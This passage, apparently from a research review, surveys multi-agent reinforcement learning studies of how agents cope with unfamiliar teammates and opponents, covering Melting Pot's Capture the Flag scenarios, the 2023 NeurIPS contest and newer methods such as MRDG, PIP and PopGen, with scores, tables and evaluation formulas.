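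A collection of eight policies in one network also beat collections of eight that had been trained separately, even when the separate ones had twice as many training updates. This early method was limited to symmetric games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, extended it to games with more players and with partly shared interests. The new algorithm works as follows:

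1. Each player starts with one policy.
2. A separate network estimates how many points each player would get from every combination of stored policies. With eight policies for each of four players, there are $8^4 = 4{,}096$ combinations, so playing them all out in every round would be expensive.
3. A solver chooses a mixture of these combinations from which no player has reason to depart, in a sense explained below.
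4. For each player, reinforcement learning trains a best response, a policy that scores as highly as possible when the other players draw theirs from the mixture. It reuses the shared vision and memory layers.
5. The algorithm copies the new policy into the shared network and penalises any change to how the network plays the old ones.
6. The process repeats until no player's best response gains more than a tiny amount over the mixture.

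The penalty in step 5 is meant to stop training from changing old policies by accident. Liu and colleagues give the example of a game in which player one announces a direction and player two earns a reward for choosing any other. If player one always announces "left", player two never practises its reply to "right". Its behaviour in that situation is therefore arbitrary, and further training may change it without affecting any score so far. A later player one that has learned to exploit the old behaviour would then face an opponent whose behaviour keeps changing.

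### Coarse correlated equilibrium

The mixture in step 3 is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Imagine a trusted referee who draws a combination of policies at random, with known probabilities, and privately tells each player which one to use. The mixture is an equilibrium if no player could do better on average by deciding beforehand to ignore the referee and always use some other policy, while everybody else obeys. In symbols, if $\sigma$ is the referee's distribution over combinations $a$, and $G_p$ is player $p$'s score, then

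$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma}\big[G_p(a'_p,\,a_{\neg p})\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma}\big[G_p(a)\big]$$

for every player $p$ and every alternative $a'_p$. Here $a_{\neg p}$ stands for what the other players do.

Liu and colleagues compare the referee to a traffic light. Drivers who choose independently at a junction sometimes collide or all wait. A light lets them take turns, and no driver gains by ignoring it.

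In the two-lane game, the referee could toss a coin and announce either "player one left, player two right" or the reverse. If both players follow the announcement, they each score 1 every time. A player who ignored it and always went left would average 0.5, so following it is an equilibrium. Using either of the two arrangements every time is also an equilibrium. So is having each player choose a lane by an independent coin toss, since both then average 0.5 and neither can improve on that alone.

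Reaching an equilibrium therefore doesn't ensure that agents will play well with strangers. Two training runs could each reach a perfect equilibrium in the two-lane game, and agents from different runs could still score 0 together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which equilibrium their algorithm will reach or whether it will be a good one. They tested the algorithm on six small games where a program can compute the equilibrium conditions exactly. It approached an equilibrium in all six, but not the best one in a trading game where both players get the same reward.

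The guarantee is much stronger in a zero-sum game between two players, where equilibrium play at least breaks even on average against any opponent if the game favors neither side. Capture the Flag is zero-sum between teams, but its four players each choose their own actions, and the definition above covers only what one player could gain by changing alone. Suppose one attacker can draw the defenders away while the other takes the flag, and neither half of the plan helps without the other. No single player would gain by adopting its half, so a mixture could meet the definition and still lose to a pair who used the whole plan.

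### The 2024 capture-the-flag experiment

The game had two players on each team and much the same painting rules as paintball. Every capture gave each member of the scoring team 10 points and took 10 from each opponent, and there were no shaped rewards. The algorithm still learned to play, so the sparse rewards that were probably an obstacle for the 2021 baselines can be overcome, at least with two players on each team.

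It found a series of eight policies. Over the first few rounds, the players learned to defend their own base, then to camp in the opposing base, and finally to follow a teammate. They also learned to time their attacks around the short delay before a player can fire again. Later policies generally did better than earlier ones when they played each other.

To find out how close the mixture was to equilibrium, Liu and colleagues trained new agents to exploit it. Each took one player's place and trained with a teammate and against two opponents from the mixture. The mixture scores 0 on average, so an exploiter that scored above 0 had improved on it. They trained six exploiters for each round and used the best one's score. Some started from scratch, and others inherited the population's vision and memory layers.

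Exploiters improved on the mixtures from the first five rounds but not on later ones. The inherited layers helped a lot, especially in later rounds, when the other players were strong. Using only agents that started from scratch, the researchers would have concluded after three rounds that nothing better was left to find. Sharing skills between policies therefore saved time and let training continue to stronger play.

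This result also weakens the claim that the final mixture was near equilibrium. The agents that started from scratch missed existing improvements, so the better-prepared ones may also have missed some a few rounds later. These better-prepared agents had also inherited their vision and memory from the population they were trying to beat, and could have overlooked some of the same things.

A second experiment tested adaptation to a teammate. One player controlled the rear leg of a simulated running animal and the other controlled the front leg, and both earned a reward for its speed. Early on, the rear-leg player learned to lift the front of the body off the ground so that its unskilled partner couldn't get in the way. The researchers later trained a rear-leg policy for any mixture of the stored partners, without telling it which partner it had. The policy first tried moving with its partner,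 then took over or cooperated depending on how the partner responded. The policy adapted, but it had practised with all of these partners, so it only had to recognise which one was present.

### Was this Melting Pot's paintball?

Liu and colleagues based their game on Melting Pot's Capture the Flag but halved the number of players. They also made brick walls block a player's view, so that agents would have to infer more about what the others were doing. They report no matches against Melting Pot's held-out bots. Those bots had learned to play in teams of four and could see through walls, so they would probably have played the new version badly.

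The value of a capture may also differ. Liu and colleagues give 10 points as the default, but the reimplementation in *Paintball* uses 1. If the 2021 tests also used 10, the trained teams that lost by about 13 points conceded only about one more flag per match than they captured, though they still did no better than random players.

The 2024 results therefore can't be added to the Melting Pot scores. They show that a better training method can produce competent play in a closely related game, but not how well the resulting agents would do in Melting Pot's own scenarios.

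### Relatives and outsiders

Neither study tested its Capture the Flag agents against players with a different kind of training. Beating its own earlier policies is the weakest evidence that an agent can adapt, because it trained against them. The 2024 algorithm rewards each new policy for beating the same mixture of policies it later faces in testing. New exploiters are a harder test, since they look for weaknesses that the population has never had to defend. But they can practise against a fixed target for as long as they need, whereas a newcomer in Melting Pot has to adapt to the other players within a single match.

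Agents from separate runs of the same program, as in McKee's tournament, are new to each other, but they share a learning algorithm, a network design and a set of rewards. These make some styles of play much more likely than others. For example, no run in that tournament rewarded agents only for shooting opponents, so a style that depends on such a reward might never have appeared.

The 2021 King of the Hill results show how much this can matter. V-MPO's team drew with the bots most closely related to it, so a test against only those bots would have missed its weakness against spawn camping. But the team easily beat the A3C bots, so less familiar opponents aren't always harder.

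The Yokai experiment by Wolski and colleagues suggested that partners from separate training runs can be unfamiliar enough, but all of its agents pursued the same reward. It doesn't show how agents would do with partners trained to pursue a different reward, as many of Melting Pot's bots were.

Giving agents different rewards is also a practical way to create more variety. McKee and colleagues gave the four agents in some HarvestPatch groups different preferences about how to share rewards. Expected action variation rose from 0.30 to 0.37, while giving all four the same preference left it at 0.30. Adding more agents looks less promising for paintball, because DeepMind's baselines already trained in pools of eight, and in McKee's game pools of eight gained nearly as much as pools of sixteen.

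## From the 2023 contest to the tests of 2026

In 2023, researchers from MIT, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind opened Melting Pot to outside teams in a contest at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part. The winning program followed rules its makers had written by hand and used no learning. In one game, its copies began each episode with a set of moves that let them recognise one another.

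### Four games without opposing teams

The contest, described in *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), used four of the suite's games. Two were the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma and the river-cleaning game Clean Up. In the third, Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players plant and eat berries. The most common colour ripens fastest, but players prefer different colours. In the fourth, Territory: Rooms, nine players claim walls for reward and can break into one another's rooms and shoot one another permanently out of the game.

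None of the four games sets one team against another, which follows from what the organisers wanted to measure. They were looking for agents that reach their own goals in ways that also raise social welfare, which they defined as the total reward of all $N$ players:

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i.$$

They kept only scenarios in which an agent can do both. In paintball this total is always zero, so a player can't raise it even by working well with teammates.

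Teams first had 22 public scenarios to use however they liked, including for training, which Melting Pot's ordinary rules forbid. The organisers then made 51 new scenarios for the final ranking and kept the bots' code private. For ten days, however, teams could submit entries, see their average result on 12 of the 51, and make changes, so the final test was not entirely new to them. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the new scenarios resembled the public ones more than intended.

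Of the 73 teams that submitted agents in the first phase, 23 reached the final, and 8 of those scored above 1.0, the score of DeepMind's best agent in each scenario. A team's score is calculated by averaging its results within each game, then averaging those four figures (AIcrowd, 2023).

A team can average above 1.0 while scoring below the baselines in most games. Suppose an entry scores 2.6 in one game and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 in the other three. Its average is 1.1, so it counts as better than the baselines although it beat them in only one game. The top two teams' results were similarly uneven, extremely good in a few games and very bad in others. Trivedi and colleagues write that they should have ranked the teams game by game.

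### How the winner recognised its own copies

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each game. In Territory: Rooms, each of its agents starts with a fixed sequence of turning around and firing the beam that claims walls. If a neighbour doesn't do the same, the agent treats it as a bot. An agent can usually see only four of the other eight players at the start, so two agents that meet later must also fire the beam as a greeting. There are only eight other players to greet, so any player that fires it more than eight times must be a bot.

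The agents then avoid the squares that bots can shoot at, use the delay after each shot, and attack. In one recorded episode, two focal agents eliminated the only bot and shared the territory.

Other teams had similar ideas. In Clean Up, team monkey_king's agents line up by the river within the first 30 steps, count one another and divide the work according to their number. Trivedi and colleagues also describe a scenario in which the bots start cleaning once a focal agent does. The focal agents line up to identify one another, get the bots cleaning, and then leave to eat apples.

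These greetings are private conventions, like those of the Hanabi agents, but the contest teams used theirs to tell strangers from partners and treat the strangers worse. This worked because many scenarios mix several focal agents with bots, and only the focal agents' rewards count toward the score. High-scoring teams often left the bots with low rewards, especially if the teams' agents followed hand-written rules.

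This trick is of little use in the paintball scenarios. An agent that joins three bots has no copy of itself to recognise. When focal agents fill a whole team, every teammate is a copy or a training partner, and the opponents are a different colour.

The hand-written entries offer little evidence about learned teamwork, but several of the other successful teams trained their agents. Their accounts show how self-play can fail even when designers add rewards to guide it. One team, Tess-v1, wanted its agents in Allelopathic Harvest to plant red berries and zap anyone who planted another colour, so it rewarded both. After some training, all the agents planted red, which left nobody to zap, and the agents forgot that zapping was rewarded. The team solved this by replacing half of the sixteen players, and later three quarters, with players that acted at random.

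A different team, MeltingTeam, tried training with bots from the public scenarios. This slowed training without helping much, and the team left the bots out of its final entry. It also considered teaching its agents to cooperate with one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma and defect against bots, but couldn't find a way for them to tell the two apart from the image alone. Another team, rookie, mixed up the codes for red and blue berries, discovered the mistake on the last day and did poorly in the berry game.

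Trivedi and colleagues announced a successor contest for agents built on language models, using Concordia, a platform for simulating social situations in text.

### What the scores imply about ability

A single average can't show whether an entry did well because it adapted to others or because it was good at harvesting and shooting. *Beyond the high score* tries to separate the two by comparing each entry's results across different kinds of scenarios.

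The contest's organisers had tagged every scenario with its social demands, chosen from a list of 16. The reanalysis uses seven: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, coping with time pressure, dealing with prosocial newcomers, and being a visitor among a majority of bots. It leaves out demands associated with higher scores, since a demand should make a scenario harder, and merges demands that always occurred together. For instance, "teaching" and "sanctioning" applied to the same scenarios, so no analysis could separate their effects.

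For each entry, the researchers estimated eight main numbers between 0 and 1. Seven are abilities, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_7$, one for each demand. The eighth, the base chance $\rho$, takes an ability's place whenever a scenario lacks the corresponding demand. The expected score in scenario $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_{ij}, \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if scenario } i \text{ has demand } j,\\ \rho & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

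The factors multiply, so strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another. A demand lowers the expected score only if the entry's ability is below its base chance.

The next table applies the formula to two entries, using the published estimates. Team 1 is the contest's winner.

| | Base chance | Reciprocity | Expected score, no demands | Expected score, reciprocity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
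| Team 1, entry 3 | 0.837 | 0.416 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Team 4, entry 15 | 0.811 | 0.820 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The winner has the higher expected score when a scenario makes no special demands, but a demand for reciprocity halves that score. The other entry's expected score is about the same with or without that demand. The two entries' base chances are almost the same, but when there are no demands the formula raises them to the seventh power, so the small difference matters.

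In the contest, high-scoring entries tended to have high base chances, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winner's three entries have reciprocity estimates of 0.41 to 0.42, compared with 0.50 to 0.83 for the entries of Teams 2 to 8. The researchers suggest that leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation wasn't advantageous.

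The winner's best entry was also unusually good as a visitor, with an ability of 0.97, compared with 0.50 to 0.75 for Teams 2 to 8. Its agents did well even when bots outnumbered them, which suggests they didn't succeed only by teaming up with their own copies. This doesn't show that they adapted to the majority, though, because an agent that dodges and shoots well could get the same result without adapting.

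The researchers say a high base chance could mean either that a team exploited scenarios with few social demands or just that its agents were competent. The model also doesn't account for which game a scenario belongs to. If an entry is bad at Prisoner's Dilemma for some technical reason, and that game has most of the reciprocity scenarios, the entry will appear to lack reciprocity.

The researchers tested the model by predicting results they had held back. For most entries, they divided the 80 episodes in each scenario into 16 blocks of five, which gave 816 average scores. They fitted the model to 653 of these and predicted the other 163. The model did better than guessing the entry's overall average for most entries, but not all. Flexible black-box methods did slightly better than the model. For several entries, no method predicted much of the variation in scores. The researchers compared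 ability profiles only where the model explained more than a quarter of that variation.

Even that is a fairly easy test, because it doesn't require the model to predict results in new scenarios. The number 653 isn't a multiple of 16, so the split can't have kept every scenario's blocks together. A random split would put nearly every scenario in both sets, so the model could do well by learning which of these 51 scenarios each entry did poorly in.

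Some of the estimates are also very uncertain. The winner's teaching ability, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.93. The profiles are better evidence of large differences between entries, which the contest's average hid, than of how prosocial any one entry was.

### New teammates and new opponents together

The contest had many kinds of unfamiliar agents but no opposing teams. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, set a task closer to paintball's lone-agent scenarios. They train one agent, the learner, to join unfamiliar teammates against unfamiliar opponents in a setting that is also new to it.

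Their method, MRDG, stores policies for the other players during training and draws the learner's teammates and opponents from this collection. The learner also has a memory of what other players saw and did. At each step it looks up the situations most like its own and finds the action that each player most often took there. A second neural network, called a hypernetwork, turns those actions into part of the learner's own policy. The learner can therefore change its behaviour during a game without further training.

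The clearest test of teamwork against opponents used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft. The learner trained in battles of three against three and eight against eight, then fought in a team of five against six. Its team won 76% of the time with MRDG, compared with 58%, 41% and 29% with three earlier methods.

This shows that the learner copes better when the map, the size of both teams and the players' behaviour all differ from training, but not which of these changes it copes with. The test players may also be policies held back from the same collection as the training players. In that case they would be related to the learner's usual partners, like the agents from separate runs in DeepMind's Capture the Flag studies.

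Wang and colleagues chose six Melting Pot games and one test scenario from each. They trained each method four times per game. The table gives the average reward and its standard deviation. RPM, CSP and ODITS are the three earlier methods.

| Game | MRDG | RPM | CSP | ODITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 34 ± 7 | 27 ± 5 | 26 ± 3 | 20 ± 8 |
| Clean Up | 233 ± 29 | 152 ± 43 | 87 ± 55 | 18 ± 31 |
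| Pure Coordination | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.66 ± 0.13 | 0.18 ± 0.15 | 0.18 ± 0.05 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 12.3 ± 0.6 | 9.8 ± 1.4 | 6.1 ± 0.8 | 5.6 ± 2.1 |
| Rationalizable Coordination | 2.06 ± 0.25 | 1.65 ± 0.38 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 0.17 ± 0.05 |
| Stag Hunt | 14.6 ± 1.3 | 13.7 ± 2.2 | 2.6 ± 4.3 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |

MRDG came first in every game and RPM second. RPM also trains agents with a collection of stored policies, but has no memory lookup or hypernetwork. In Stag Hunt, their results are too close to tell apart with four runs each, so most of MRDG's performance there may come from training with varied partners.

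Removing either the stored policies or the hypernetwork lowered MRDG's scores. Its Stag Hunt score fell from 14.6 to 7.9 without the stored policies and to 7.0 without the hypernetwork. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, removing the stored policies lowered the score much less (from 12.3 to 10.2) than removing the hypernetwork did (from 12.3 to 6.7).

The comparison includes neither a random player nor an exploiter, so it shows which method is better but not how close any of them comes to good play. Each game also has only one scenario, so a method could have done well because it happened to suit the bots in that scenario.

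### Partners who are out of sight

In paintball, teammates are often out of view. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train agents to estimate where an unseen partner is and what it will do next.

Their method, PIP, first trains a group of ordinary agents, records them playing together, and fits a model to the recordings that can generate new partners in a similar range of styles. A plain version of this model has trouble telling styles apart, because one player's view leaves out much of what explains its behaviour. Yang and colleagues therefore train a first model on everything that either player can see, then use it to teach a second model that gets only one player's view.

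The agent then trains with partners from the second model. It also practises predicting the partner's location and next actions, and the training program checks these predictions against the truth. In a test, the agent has only its own view and predictions.

Yang and colleagues tested agents in Melting Pot's game Coop Mining, reduced to two players. They paired each trained agent for 100 episodes with each of three official bots that had not appeared in training: a cooperator, a defector and one with mixed behaviour. PIP averaged 213.5, compared with 171.3 for GAMMA and 153.1 for GOAT, two earlier methods that also generate partners.

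This is a gain of about 25% over GAMMA. A different group made the bots, so the result is better evidence than a test with related bots would be. But the average covers all three bots, so we can't tell from it whether PIP worked better with the cooperator or just mined more efficiently beside the defector.

Experiments in Burrito, a cooking game for two, give more direct evidence that the predictions help with teamwork. Each player saw only a 7-by-7 window. In a kitchen with an open layout, and with twelve held-out partners, the results were:

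| Training method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| GAMMA | 163.3 |
| With the improved partner model only | 181.6 |
| With the predictions only | 183.1 |
| With both (PIP) | 249.0 |

Each part alone adds about 20 points, and together they add 86. Predicting a partner's movements may not help an agent much if its training partners all behave alike.

The researchers also blocked the predictions from reaching the part of the network that chooses actions, and changed nothing else. The score fell most with the partners who spent the most time out of view, which would not be expected if the agent succeeded only by cooking fast. In a separate study, 66 people each played with PIP, GAMMA and GOAT without knowing which was which. They earned the most with PIP and most often ranked it first for ease of cooperation.

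### Which Melting Pot games researchers choose

The contest, Wang and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues used nine different Melting Pot games in total, with Clean Up and the Prisoner's Dilemma each appearing twice. None of the nine has opposing teams, so these studies add no scores to the paintball results of 2021 and 2022 and provide none for Predator-Prey or Hidden Agenda. Other studies, including *CoDreamer* (2024) and Liu and colleagues' work with their modified Capture the Flag, use the suite's games but not its held-out tests.

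Three studies are too few to establish a trend, but researchers have plausible reasons to avoid paintball. The contest's definition of cooperation excludes it. Much of the research on unfamiliar partners assumes two players with a shared reward, while paintball has eight players on two sides. A researcher with a new method for adapting to teammates would also first have to get the agents to capture a flag at all, which DeepMind's baselines hardly managed.

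### A hundred episodes with the same teammate

A newcomer in Melting Pot has one episode to work out what the other players are doing. More time might help, particularly for an agent trained to learn from experience. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*.

In-context learning is improvement without any change to the neural network. The network receives a record of what has happened so far and adjusts its behaviour, much as a chatbot can follow an example in its prompt. One method, algorithm distillation, trains a network on the complete learning histories of other agents, from early, unskilled play to later, skilled play, in the hope that it will learn how to improve. Another, the decision-pretrained transformer, learns to predict what an expert would do, given a record of play. Both had worked well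 for agents acting alone.

Jing and colleagues used OvercookedV2, a two-player cooking game in which each player sees only a 5-by-5 area and the requested recipe keeps changing. For every kitchen, they recorded agents learning to cook with 80 trained teammates and kept about 150 million steps of play. The test teammates were hand-written programs of four types, from the first, which does very little by itself, to the fourth, which can run the kitchen almost alone.

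Each test lasted 100 episodes with the same teammate. An episode has 100 steps, so an agent had 10,000 steps to get to know its partner, ten times the length of a paintball match. These are the average rewards in two of the six familiar kitchens:

| Teammate | Simple kitchen: distillation | Simple kitchen: pretrained | Simple kitchen: random | Wide kitchen: distillation | Wide kitchen: pretrained | Wide kitchen: random |
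|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (least independent) | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.6 | −18.0 | −23.4 | 0.0 |
| Type 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 | −3.6 | −11.1 | 0.0 |
| Type 3 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 5.1 | −3.5 | −19.8 | 0.0 |
| Type 4 (most independent) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.2 | −6.3 | −9.3 | 0.0 |

In the simple kitchen, the score depends almost entirely on the teammate. A random player beside a type 4 cook gets 35.2 points, so the 40.0 that both trained agents get is little evidence of teamwork. DeepMind's bots also did most of the cooking in one of the 2021 games, so the scores there depended largely on the bots too. In the wide kitchen, the trained agents did worse than random players with every type of teammate, probably because they lost points for serving the wrong dish.

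Averaged over all six kitchens, algorithm distillation scored 8.1, while the pretrained transformer and random play both scored 7.4. In new kitchens, algorithm distillation scored 2.6, the pretrained transformer 6.9 and random play 8.0. A third method, which trains on the same records but optimises directly for reward, scored 8.3 in familiar kitchens and 3.4 in new ones.

The agents' scores also stayed flat over 100 episodes, which is more telling than the low averages because the scores should have risen if the agents had been learning about their teammates. Larger networks and longer records helped only a little. Showing the agents their teammate's actions helped in some kitchens and hurt in others, so missing information doesn't seem to be the main problem.

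All three methods learned from recordings and never practised with a partner. This is a serious handicap, because the agents have no experience of situations the recordings don't contain. The results give strong reason to doubt that these methods can adapt to unfamiliar partners in this game. They don't show that agents in general can't learn to adapt, and PIP's results in another kitchen game suggest that some can.

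### The worst partner

*POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) also reports each agent's score with the partner it does worst with, because an average over many partners can hide a complete failure with one of them.

PopGen uses a language model to create training partners. The model first writes many short descriptions of ways to play, such as a cook who only carries onions to the pot, and selects the best. It then writes a program for each selected description. A second model checks recordings of each program's play to see whether it behaves as described, and a third suggests corrections. An agent then trains with the finished programs by ordinary reinforcement learning, practising most with the partners it finds hardest.

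The usual measures of variety compare agents' actions or paths, so they count differences that don't matter to a teammate, as McKee and colleagues had noticed. PopGen instead measures variety by how much the written descriptions differ in meaning.

Starting from the same descriptions, Teiletche and colleagues also compared writing a bot's program directly with training the bot on chosen rewards, as DeepMind did for most of its Melting Pot bots. The second model rated the written programs as behaving as intended in 66% of recordings, compared with 43% for bots trained on rewards chosen by a language model. Agents that practised with the written programs also did better with unfamiliar players in all four games tested.

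The games were a meeting task, a foraging task, a hunting game called Predator-Prey (not Melting Pot's game of that name) and *Overcooked*. The strangers were programs that the researchers wrote in advance without a language model. PopGen's agents had the highest average in every game. In the meeting task and *Overcooked*, though, their lead over CoMeDi, a method that trains agents with deliberately incompatible partners, was within the variation between runs.

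These are the scores with the worst partner, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations:

| Method | Meeting | Foraging | Predator-Prey | *Overcooked* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 31.2 ± 44.6 |
| Self-play partners | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 1.04 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Self-play partners of varied skill | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.07 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
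| Partners with a bonus for variety | 0.62 ± 0.57 | 0.68 ± 0.14 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 2.3 ± 3.7 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 ± 0.52 | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.64 ± 0.21 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |

PopGen's lead is convincing in Predator-Prey and tiny in the meeting and foraging tasks. In *Overcooked*, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so most of the points must have come from one or two of the five runs. A typical PopGen agent may still do badly with its worst partner in that game.

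The agents that scored zero in *Overcooked* had not learned a task that their training partners usually did for them. In both groups of self-play partners, most had learned to fetch onions, so an agent that trained with them rarely had to. With the held-out partners, it never put an onion in the pot, which made it useless to a partner that served the soup. PopGen's agents, by contrast, divided their effort almost evenly among loading onions, starting the pot, filling dishes and serving, and changed their role to suit the partner.

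The number of different partners also mattered. In an *Overcooked* experiment, Teiletche and colleagues gave each agent eight training partners, but made some of them copies. With one or two distinct partners among the eight, every agent scored about zero with at least one stranger. With three or more, the score with the worst stranger rose sharply, to as much as 39 on average. Variety among the written descriptions and the average score with strangers both levelled off at about four distinct partners.

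## What the team scenarios leave unmeasured

Trivedi and colleagues, who ran the 2023 contest, call Melting Pot a measure of cooperative intelligence because a group of agents does well if its members can cooperate with one another and with strangers. The paintball scenarios support only a weaker claim, because an agent can fail them for several reasons that the score doesn't separate, and it can do well while behaving in ways people wouldn't want from a teammate or an opponent.

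### Two kinds of stranger

Each paintball player has three teammates and four opponents, and either group may or may not be familiar from training. That gives four combinations:

| | Familiar opponents | Unfamiliar opponents |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar teammates** | Self-play | Four focal agents against four bots |
| **Unfamiliar teammates** | No scenario | One focal agent and three bots against four bots |

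Self-play scores are always 0, so only the two tests on the right are informative. Both have unfamiliar opponents, so if a lone agent does badly, the cause may be its new teammates, its new opponents or a lack of skill.

Both tests use the same bots as opponents, so it is tempting to compare them and put any difference down to the teammates. But the lone agent's new teammates may also be better or worse players than its old ones. A simple correction assumes that each player's effect on the result adds up. If a whole focal team scores $T$, each member accounts for $T/4$. A lone agent that scores $A$ with the same bots then pays a penalty for playing with strangers of

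$$\frac{T}{4} - A.$$

Random players are a good check on this formula because they have no shared habits to lose, so their penalty should be close to 0. In the 2021 Capture the Flag tests with A3C bots, the penalty is −12.9/4 + 3.8, or about 0.6 points. In King of the Hill with the bots that stay near the hill, it is −990.4/4 + 603.8, or 356 points. In that game, the damage from several bad players isn't the sum of the damage from each, and the formula wrongly counts the difference as a penalty for playing with strangers.

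The missing scenario would put one focal agent and three bots against four of the agent's training partners. If a fourth bot took the agent's place, the bots' average margin against the focal team would be $-T$. If the mixed team's average margin is $M$, the agent has changed the result by $M+T$. In the existing test, where the opponents are bots, the agent changes the result by $A$. The agent has the same teammates and replaces the same kind of bot in both, so a large gap between $M+T$ and $A$ would suggest that the agent's effect depends on its opponents.

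For V-MPO's agents and the bots that stay near the hill, $T$ was −3.2 and $A$ was −55.4. If the missing test gave an $M$ of 3, the agent would be about as useful as a bot against familiar opponents, and unfamiliar opponents would explain the poor result in the existing test. If $M$ were −52, the agent would lower its team's score by 55 points in both tests, and unfamiliar opponents would be an unlikely cause of the poor result.

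Melting Pot's main score would not work for this scenario, because it would average the lone agent's return with those of the four focal agents on the other team:

$$\frac{M + 4(-M)}{5} = -0.6M.$$

The score would fall as the agent did better with its new teammates, so researchers would have to count only the lone agent's return.

To separate unfamiliarity from skill, they could borrow the method of the Hanabi experiments and run the same training twice. Suppose the two runs produce groups F and G. A team from F, a team from G and mixed teams with two agents from each would all play the same bots, and the cost of playing with strangers would be

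$$\tfrac12\,(T_F + T_G) - T_{\text{mixed}}.$$

If F's team lost by 100 points, G's by 60 and the mixed teams by 200, mixing would have increased the average loss by 120 points, from 80 to 200. Mixed teams are on average as skilled as the unmixed ones, so differences in skill should roughly cancel out. This test needs no new bots, and Agapiou and colleagues already had three training runs of every method in 2022.

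Leibo and colleagues had a narrower purpose for the lone-agent scenarios, where an agent that works well with its new teammates "can tip the balance". The score shows how much a newcomer contributes to a team, but not why. Wang and colleagues argue for changing the task, the teammates and the opponents all at once, since an agent in practical use may have to deal with changes in all three. If an agent fails such a test, the researchers still have to find out what went wrong.

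### How unfamiliar the bots are

An agent's score with unfamiliar players depends on how much they differ from the ones it trained with, and neither version of Melting Pot measures this difference. Paintball had five populations of bots in 2021 and three in 2022. DeepMind trained the 2021 bots with two of the algorithms it tested, so the bots were more familiar to some agents than to others. V-MPO's agents tied with bots that had the same algorithm and reward, while none of the bots shared both with OPRE's agents. A ranking of algorithms on these scenarios may partly reflect how similar each algorithm's training was to the bots'.

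The 2022 version makes it easy to train agents that resemble the bots they are tested against. For Capture the Flag, Agapiou and colleagues recommend the same shaped rewards they used to train the bots. A researcher who follows this advice will test agents against bots that learned from identical rewards on the same map, which is much like ordinary cross-play between training runs.

For King of the Hill, they also published the settings that produced the spawn campers. Training with the official test bots is banned, but otherwise "anything goes". Researchers could therefore make their own spawn campers and train their agents against them. The agents would never have met the official bots, but a good score would no longer show that they can handle an unfamiliar tactic.

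Researchers could roughly measure how differently the bots and focal agents act by computing McKee and colleagues' expected action variation between them in situations from test matches. This would also count differences that don't matter to a teammate, but it would at least distinguish near-copies of the focal agents from players with a different style.

The bots also have to generalise, because they haven't trained with the focal agents. Leibo and colleagues recognised this, so they trained the bots alongside some players that were likely to resemble future focal agents. In Running with Scissors, for example, bots that specialised in rock, paper or scissors trained with others that received the game's ordinary reward. But the final quality check couldn't cover every kind of focal agent.

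This makes both good and bad scores harder to interpret. V-MPO's team may have beaten the A3C bots by 628 points because it adapted well, or because the bots had never met such opponents and played badly. When a lone agent and three bots get in each other's way, the bots may contribute just as much to the problem, but only the agent's score drops.

Leibo and colleagues expect the tests to improve as researchers use better agents to make new bots. Paintball would benefit because the 2022 revision reduced its variety.

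### Effects on the other players

The main score leaves out the bots' rewards. Leibo and colleagues chose this score because it is easy to interpret and lets researchers compare algorithms. They say anyone who plans to deploy agents should also check what happens to the bots, since this may indicate how the agents would affect people. They propose two secondary measures.

One is the background per-capita return, which is the bots' average total reward. The other, background positive-income equality, describes how evenly the bots' gains are spread:

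$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b} |r_i^+ - r_j^+|}{2b\sum_{i=1}^{b} r_i^+}.$$

Here $b$ is the number of bots, and $r_i^+$ is bot $i$'s return, or 0 if the return is negative. Suppose four bots earn 40 points between them:

| Returns | Equality $Q$ |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1 |
| 30, 10, 0, 0 | 0.375 |
| 40, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

In the middle row, the differences between pairs add up to 100. The double sum counts each pair twice, so $Q = 1 - 200/320 = 0.375$. Leibo and colleagues write that $Q$ is 0 when only one bot earns anything, but their formula gives $1/b$ in that case, which is near 0 only if there are many bots.

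A 2021 comparison of prosocial and selfish agents used both measures. It left out scenarios in which focal players outnumbered bots, because these had too few bots to measure. On average, bots earned more alongside prosocial agents. The exceptions were the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking games, where the prosocial agents were poor partners because they hadn't learned to do their part.

Prosocial agents usually didn't make the bots' returns less equal either. An exception was Chicken in the Matrix, where they greatly increased the bots' average return but made the returns slightly less equal. In this game, a player who chooses "hawk" gets 5 points against a "dove" and nothing against another hawk, while two doves get 3 each. Leibo and colleagues think the agents added cooperative players to the game, but not every bot found one to exploit.

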